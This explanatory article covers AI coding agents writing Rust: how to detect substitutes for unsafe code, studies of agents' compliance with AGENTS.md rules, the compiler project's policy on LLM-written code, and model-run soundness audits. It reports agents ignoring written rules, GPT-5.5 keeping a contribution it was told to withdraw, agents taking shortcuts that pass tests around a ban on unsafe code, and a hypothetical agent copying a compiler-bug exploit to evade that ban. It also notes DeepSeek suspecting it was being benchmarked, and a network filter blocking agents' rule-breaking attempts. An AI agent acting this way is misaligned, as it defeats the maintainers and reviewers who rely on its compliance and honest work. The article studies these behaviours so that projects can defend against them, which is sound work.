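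One repair is to give each item a permanent identifier and look the item up by that identifier when needed. Another is to use a container that stores a version number with each slot. The program keeps the slot's index and version, and the lookup returns nothing if the slot has since been emptied or reused. If the removal can wait, updating the count first is easier than either.

Different measurements reveal different substitutes for unsafe code:

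- **Allocation counts** reveal large clones. If no item is low, the version of `check` that borrows the fields separately makes no allocations, so a test can count them and fail if there are any.
- **Benchmarks** reveal slow code of any kind, such as the very slow Rust version of awk that passed all its tests. Timings vary on shared build servers, so small slowdowns are easy to miss.
- **Lock contention**, the time threads spend waiting for one another, reveals a lock that too many requests share. It does not reveal a needless `Mutex` in a single-threaded program, where nothing ever waits.

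None of these settings would reveal the mistake with the nails. To catch it, a test must remove or reorder items between saving a position and using it, then check which item changed.

### Do written rules work as well?

Many projects put rules for agents in a text file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent loads at the start of a session. These files change what agents do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. In the same study, the files made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also reports no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. These correctness results don't count against a rule forbidding `any`, because such a rule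 is meant to change how the code looks.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of a single rule in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. They added one line to the instruction files for 86 Python tasks, requiring the comment `# @tracked` in every function the agent added or changed. They tried four wordings of the line and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

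| Wording | claude-opus-5 | claude-sonnet-5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add the comment ..." | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| The same, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| "If you add or modify a function ..." | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| "Never add or modify a function without ..." | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, never complied more than 1.3 per cent of the time. Even at the best compliance rate, 78 per cent, about 11 of every 50 sessions would break the rule, whereas a build gate could check for the comment every time. The low rates for "never" may not apply to a ban on unsafe code, because the experiment's instruction was a double negative that asked the agent to add something.

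Real projects show a similar pattern. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 written instructions against agents' commits. Agents always followed 54.4 per cent of them and never followed 37.3 per cent. The split may be less sharp than this, because a model wrote the checking scripts and about three in ten of the sampled scripts did not test the instruction correctly. Some required a file name that the instruction had given only as an example.

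Agents also often don't open the rules they are given. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, *SWE-CC*, in which agents were given links to a project's contribution rules and told to read them first. They tried to open them in only 28.9 per cent of runs, and complied with 51.8 to 63.8 per cent of the applicable rules, depending on the model and setup. Putting all the rules in one local file raised compliance by about nine percentage points on average, and the best result was 71.2 per cent.

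Compliance also depends on the type of rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that agents followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, 77 to 100 per cent of the time after a reminder or one round of feedback. But when a project banned AI contributions, no agent refused the work on its own, and GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the instructions told it to withdraw. A ban on unsafe code is less demanding, since the agent can still finish the task another way. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a rules file together with a filter on network requests and found that agents rarely tried to break the rules, and the filter blocked every attempt.

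When a lint can reliably detect violations of a rule, enforcing the rule in the build is better than relying on written guidance. Written rules are still useful for the rest. For example, no standard lint can express the rule in Bun's guide against cloning a vector to escape a borrow, because the rule depends on why the clone is there.

The two also work well together. If `stock` sets its ban in the source code instead of in `Cargo.toml`, it can include advice:

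```rust
#![forbid(unsafe_code, reason = "borrow the fields separately")]
```

The compiler prints the reason with the error, so the agent reads the advice at the moment it has to choose another repair.

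## Reviewing what remains: the Rust compiler project's rules and audits run by models

A build gate can require a written exception for every unsafe block, but someone still has to judge whether the code inside is correct. The Bun port has about 13,000 unsafe blocks. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 2,170 hours to review them, or 54 weeks of 40 hours. A fast read of the whole port would take roughly half as long.

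Ten minutes may not be enough, because a reviewer usually has to read more than the unsafe block. *iddqd, or the hardest kind of unsafe Rust* (Paharia, 2026) describes three levels of difficulty. Paharia works at the computer maker Oxide and is the main author of iddqd, a Rust library of maps (tables that find a record by its key).

Unsafe code is easiest to review when everything that matters is in one function, as in `split_at_mut`, where the unsafe block depends on the assertion and arithmetic above it. A list type whose `get` method checks a position against a stored length before following a raw pointer is harder to review, because the reviewer also has to read every method that can change the length.

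Unsafe code is hardest to review when it calls functions that its users supply. Suppose a function gets an item count from an iterator (a source of successive items), reserves memory for that many items and writes them there through a raw pointer. An iterator written in safe Rust can report zero items and then produce ten, which makes the function write past the end of the memory it reserved. The reviewer therefore has to consider every safe program that somebody could write, even unreasonable ones.

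These levels suggest an order for reading. The group sizes below are invented, but they add up to Bun's total:

| What the block depends on | Blocks | How many to read | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that users supply, or a pointer kept after the function returns | 1,000 | All | 30 | 500 |
| Fields that other functions can change | 3,000 | All | 10 | 500 |
| Only the lines around it | 9,000 | A random 300 | 10 | 50 |

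The total falls to 1,050 hours, about half, and the reviewer reads the most dangerous code first. But if all 300 sampled blocks are sound, the reviewer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 1 per cent of that group are faulty, which could still mean nearly 90 blocks. The alternative is to reduce the number of blocks to review. Bun's audit counted 13,365 blocks and classed about 9,300 as removable. If the team removed those, the remaining 4,000 or so would take about 670 hours to review at the original rate, plus the time to review the removals.

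### What the compiler project asks of contributors

The volunteers who maintain the Rust compiler have to review code from strangers, many of whom now use models. The Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code* identifies the main risks as overwhelming volume and lack of understanding. Its rules for contributors who use a model are strict:

- Before writing any code, find a reviewer who volunteers to look at it.
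- Write safety comments, documentation comments, the wording of compiler messages and all soundness-critical code yourself. A model may review these but not write them from scratch.
- Disclose the use of a model, and write the disclosure yourself.
- Write the description of the pull request and all comments on GitHub yourself.

Under the softer guidelines, contributors should start with one pull request at a time and keep it small enough that they and the reviewer can understand every part. They should leave issues marked as easy to people who write the code themselves. The project will not merge a model's code without tests. A disclosure should explain what the model did, for example that it traced a bug to a particular line. An automatic "Generated with Claude Code" is not a good disclosure, because the reviewers don't care which model it was.

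The Bun port was handled in almost the opposite way. Agents wrote both the unsafe code and the comments justifying it, and a million lines arrived in one change. Sumner was free to do that because he led the project. The compiler's reviewers usually don't know the contributor that well or have that much control over what happens next.

### Why a safety comment is weak evidence

A safety comment explains why an unsafe block meets the conditions that the compiler can't check. Writing one makes a person work out the argument, or at least gives them a chance to notice that there isn't one. A model can write an equally fluent comment based on how the code looks, so reviewers can't tell from the comment alone whether the model checked anything. They can still use it as a list of claims to test.

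Even experts' comments can be wrong. One of iddqd's maps lets a program loop over its items and change them. An unsafe block extends the lifetime of each mutable reference, and the comment in Paharia's simplified version justifies this by pointing out that the positions in the index are all different, so no two references lead to the same item. That sounds obvious, but Oxide found a way to break it:

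1. A program looks up the item in slot 0, and the map remembers the slot.
2. The function that compares keys, which the user supplies, begins to report that all keys are equal.
3. The program removes the item. The map searches its index again by key, stops at the entry for slot 2 and deletes that entry, but it empties slot 0.
4. The comparison function goes back to normal, and the map puts the next new item in slot 0.

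Two index entries now lead to slot 0, so the loop can hand out two mutable references to one item, which is undefined behaviour. The mistake was in the code for removing items, far from the unsafe block. Oxide changed the search to compare slots as well as keys, and added a slower fallback search that calls no user code.

Between one and three people have analysed every unsafe block in iddqd. Oxide also tests iddqd with badly behaved keys under Miri, compares its maps with a much simpler implementation and uses a model to look for attacks. Few projects could do all of this for 13,000 blocks.

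One fair objection to the compiler project's rules is that nobody can reliably tell whether a person wrote a comment or copied it from a model, so the rules mostly bind honest contributors. Another is that they limit contributions to what the reviewers have time for, while the supply of code is growing quickly. Matsakis quotes the Rust developer David Tolnay as saying that Meta's engineers have written twice as much Rust of their own this year as in the previous nine years combined.

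A more serious objection is that a current model may understand the code better than the contributor, which could well be true of a newcomer. But the reviewer needs someone who can answer questions about the change, and a newcomer who had to write the argument is better prepared to do that than one who pasted it in.

### Auditing bindings to C and C++

How well models understand soundness is partly an empirical question, and *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, a study from November by Marius Momeu and Koushik Sen, has the best evidence so far. A binding is a Rust crate that wraps a C or C++ library in a safe interface. The study's opening example concerns ssh2, a binding for remote logins. Here it is in shortened form:

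```rust
let methods = session.auth_methods("ada").unwrap();
session.auth_methods("ada").unwrap();
println!("{methods}"); // reads released memory
```

The C library returns the list of login methods in a buffer that it frees at the next call. The binding's types don't express that limit on the buffer's lifetime, so the borrow checker accepts the program, even under `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`.

Momeu and Sen ran 24 audits of git2, a binding to the version-control library libgit2, with two models: Claude Opus 5.5 and the cheaper, open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents could read the Rust and C code, write programs and run them under Miri and similar tools. The guidance varied between audits, and each version was used three times. A third model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored the results without being told which model or guidance had produced them. The audits cost $87 in total.

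The agents filed 838 findings, of which the scoring model rated one false and nine unclear. The findings came down to only 86 distinct defects, and the project's public bug reports already covered 35 of them. In most of the DeepSeek audits, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was probably taking part in a benchmark. No person graded the findings. As a check, Opus 5.5 graded a random 50, including 15 it had written itself, and found none false. If the graders were right, the true share of false findings is below about 6 per cent.

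DeepSeek tried every version of the guidance:

| Guidance | New defects in each of three audits | Findings that met the reporting rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18, 0, 14 | 31% |
| Three named objectives | 7, 1, 5 | 40% |
| A list of common hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 17% |
| Reporting rules | 2, 7, 9 | 78% |
| A target of 25 findings | 30, 30, 22 | 35% |
| All four | 14, 20, 18 | 74% |

The reporting rules, which Momeu and Sen call triage rules, require one cause per finding, stored evidence such as a program that triggers the bug, and no claim that goes beyond the evidence. The rules made the findings much more useful to a maintainer but did not help the agents find more bugs. They may also have led agents to drop real bugs they couldn't reproduce. With full guidance, Opus 5.5 set aside 91 suspicions, and the scorers thought 28 of them were real.

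The named objectives had mixed effects. DeepSeek found fewer bugs with them, perhaps because they narrowed its search. But without them, neither model reported any unnecessary unsafe code or found a new error in the documented conditions for calling an unsafe function. When the researchers asked Opus 5.5 to look only for unnecessary unsafe code, a single audit produced 28 patches, removing 85 `unsafe` keywords in total. The audit took 56 minutes and cost about $13, and the crate still built and passed its tests with each patch. This is encouraging for a team with thousands of removable blocks, though it is one audit of one crate.

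A numerical target might lead an agent to invent bugs. To test this, the researchers asked both models for 25 new defects in aws-lc-rs, a cryptography binding where earlier audits had left little to find. Each of the six audit reports listed one or two findings, none of them false, and stated that the target had not been met.

Repeated audits varied widely in what they found. Three Opus 5.5 audits with full guidance found 26 new defects between them, but only six were found by all three. Across the whole experiment, 15 of the 51 new defects were each found by only one audit. A bug report from such an agent therefore deserves attention, but a single audit that finds nothing is poor evidence that the code is sound.

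The researchers then audited 19 widely used crates, at a median cost of $42, and confirmed 269 defects, including 213 cases of undefined behaviour. They have reported 78, of which maintainers have fixed 24 and rejected none. Most of the bugs occur only when a program uses the crate in an unusual way, so attackers can't necessarily exploit them.

### What "no unsafe code" leaves to trust

Every Rust program relies on unsafe code that its author didn't write. Much of it is in the standard library, where Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory-safety bugs with an AI scanner. Some of these bugs let safe code cause undefined behaviour. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) groups them by the false assumption behind the unsafe code: that other code would not panic, that a user's functions were correct, or that the underlying system would behave as expected.

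The problem in iddqd also came from trusting a user's functions. If a panic occurs when unsafe code has left its data half-changed, the clean-up code that runs next may free the same memory twice.

The compiler's checks also have gaps. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares ways of using models to find code that breaks its own implicit rules. In one of them, the model tries to prove a program correct, and each point where the proof fails may be a bug. Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude try to prove that safe Rust is type-safe, and that Claude found dozens of counterexamples.

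The best known is a five-line program without `unsafe`. It takes a mutable reference to an element of a two-dimensional array, and the expression that computes the second index moves the inner array out and drops it. The borrow checker fails to connect the move with the borrow, so the reference points to freed memory. Miri reports the fault. The bug dates from April 2019 and was still open on 3 December, when a contributor was working on a fix. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert and had Rust developers check the example before he filed it.

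*What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) explains another hole, reported in October, that also lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust project considers this hole unlikely to cause accidental damage, because exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. An agent banned from using unsafe code could in principle copy such an example to get past a borrow error, but the result would look odd enough for a reviewer to notice.

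For ordinary projects, dependencies are the bigger worry. Just two normal-looking calls can trigger the ssh2 bug, while the compiler bugs only appear in code that hardly anyone would write. A ban on unsafe code is still worthwhile, because it removes one large source of memory errors from the project's own code.

It does nothing about other security faults. *Does Safe == Secure?* (2025) analysed 135 published security advisories about safe Rust and put logic flaws, such as poor validation of input, first among its four categories of risk. The Rust site corrode describes another kind, in which an attacker can replace a file with a link to a different one after a program checks the file's path but before it acts on it. Ubuntu 26.04 still uses the older GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of such bugs.

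### Reviewing a lock, two clones and an unsafe block

Suppose an agent working on the warehouse service gets the task of handling barcode scans. Each scan should add one to the item's count and send its name to a screen, which a separate thread controls. The agent puts the inventory behind a `Mutex` and submits this function:

```rust
#[expect(unsafe_code, reason = "the barcode driver is a C library")]
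pub fn handle_scan(shared: &Mutex<Inventory>, screen: &Sender<String>) {
    // SAFETY: `last_barcode` returns text that ends in a zero byte.
    let code = unsafe { CStr::from_ptr(last_barcode()) };
    let mut inv = shared.lock().unwrap();
    let items = inv.items.clone();
    for (i, item) in items.iter().enumerate() {
        if item.name.as_bytes() == code.to_bytes() {
            inv.items[i].count += 1;
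            screen.send(item.name.clone()).unwrap();
        }
    }
}
```

It compiles, has the required exception and comment, and passes a test that scans one hammer. A reviewer can ask about each addition in turn, and look for an answer that doesn't depend on the agent's own explanation:

| Addition | Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The lock | Does more than one thread use the inventory? | Pass `&mut Inventory` instead and build the service |
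| The copy of the list | Which conflict does it avoid? | Loop over `&mut inv.items` instead and build |
| The copy of the name | Does the screen need its own string? | The signature of `send` |
| The unsafe block | Can the pointer be null, and how long does the text last? | The driver's documentation or C code |

Assuming the service answers several browsers at once, it needs the lock, but the function holds it too long. If the screen's thread has stopped, `send` returns an error and `unwrap` panics while the lock is still held. That poisons the mutex, so one broken screen could stop all work on the inventory. The function should release the lock before it sends anything and handle a failed send.

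The copy of the list is a shortcut. A loop over `&mut inv.items` compiles without it, because the loop can change each item directly. On a long list, the copy slows every scan and keeps other threads waiting. The copy of the name should stay, because `send` takes ownership of the string and the inventory needs to keep its own copy.

The safety comment leaves out the conditions most likely to fail. Many C functions return a null pointer when they have nothing to report, as this one might before the first scan, and `CStr::from_ptr` must never receive one. The driver may also keep a single buffer for the latest barcode. If so, another thread could scan a second item while the loop is still comparing the first, which would change text that the compiler assumes stays the same while the reference is in use.

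If the documentation doesn't rule this out, `scanner` needs its own lock around every call that uses the buffer, and it should copy the text into a `String` before releasing that lock. The corrected change would then contain one more lock than the agent's version and the same number of copies. All of them would be necessary, but a reviewer who only counted constructs would think the corrected change was worse.

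### Can a model check a model's work?

With so much code to read, teams will want models to do some of this reviewing. There is good evidence that separate reviewing agents catch real faults. Bun's reviewing agents caught a double free before it was merged. *Crustify* (Momeu, Arvinte and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write new bindings and test them with memory-checking tools, and other agents review the result. The reviewing agents found and fixed 8 defects in bindings for libgit2 and 13 in bindings for the video library ffmpeg. Each defect could cause undefined behaviour and had a program that reproduced it. The writing agents' own tests had not caught these defects, which also supports the compiler project's caution about letting models write soundness-critical code.

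Neither project compared separate reviewers with a writing agent that checked its own work again, so it remains uncertain whether a fresh context helps. Research cited by Momeu and colleagues gives reasons to expect that it does. In that research, models failed to improve their answers by revising them without outside feedback and sometimes made correct ones wrong. Models also favoured their own output when judging. Momeu and colleagues' reviewing agents can run on a different model from the writers, and a reported memory bug counts only if it can be reproduced.

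The ability to run code matters for the same reason. Davidoff (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of LLMs for auditing Rust code*, used only Codex with GPT-5.5 and a prompt, but considered it essential for the model to be able to write tests and run them under Miri. The most serious bug found was a write past the end of allocated memory in part of an image decoder.

The compiler project recommends that contributors use a different model for hostile review before submitting a change. The git2 audits give this some support. With full guidance, DeepSeek's three audits found 25 new defects and Opus 5.5's found 26, with 18 in common, so each model found seven or eight that the other missed. Some of that difference would probably have appeared between two sets of audits by the same model, because single audits varied so much.

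Neither model looked for unnecessary unsafe code until asked. Models' judgments can also differ on the kind of claim that a safety comment makes. Of 17 findings about the documented conditions of unsafe functions, Fable 5.2 rated 14 as trivial, while Opus 5.5 rated 14 as real defects.

Telling the reviewing model which rule the code must obey may help most. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on 21 old bugs in four software libraries. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the faulty code and had to produce an input that triggered the bug. It found 11 bugs when given only the code and 20 when also given the rule that the code violated. When it tried to prove the code correct instead, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it.

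This gives hand-written safety comments a second use. If a person who understands the code writes down the rule, a model can search for ways to break it. Written rules may help less as models get better at inferring them. Working from the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, while the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Formal proofs don't require trust in a model's judgement, because a simple program checks every step. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Developers of the Monad blockchain report in category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* that, in their trials, formal verification caught faults that models had overlooked. But a proof covers only the property that somebody chose to state. A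 proof that the inventory code never reads freed memory would be valid even though the code added 20 drills to the nails.
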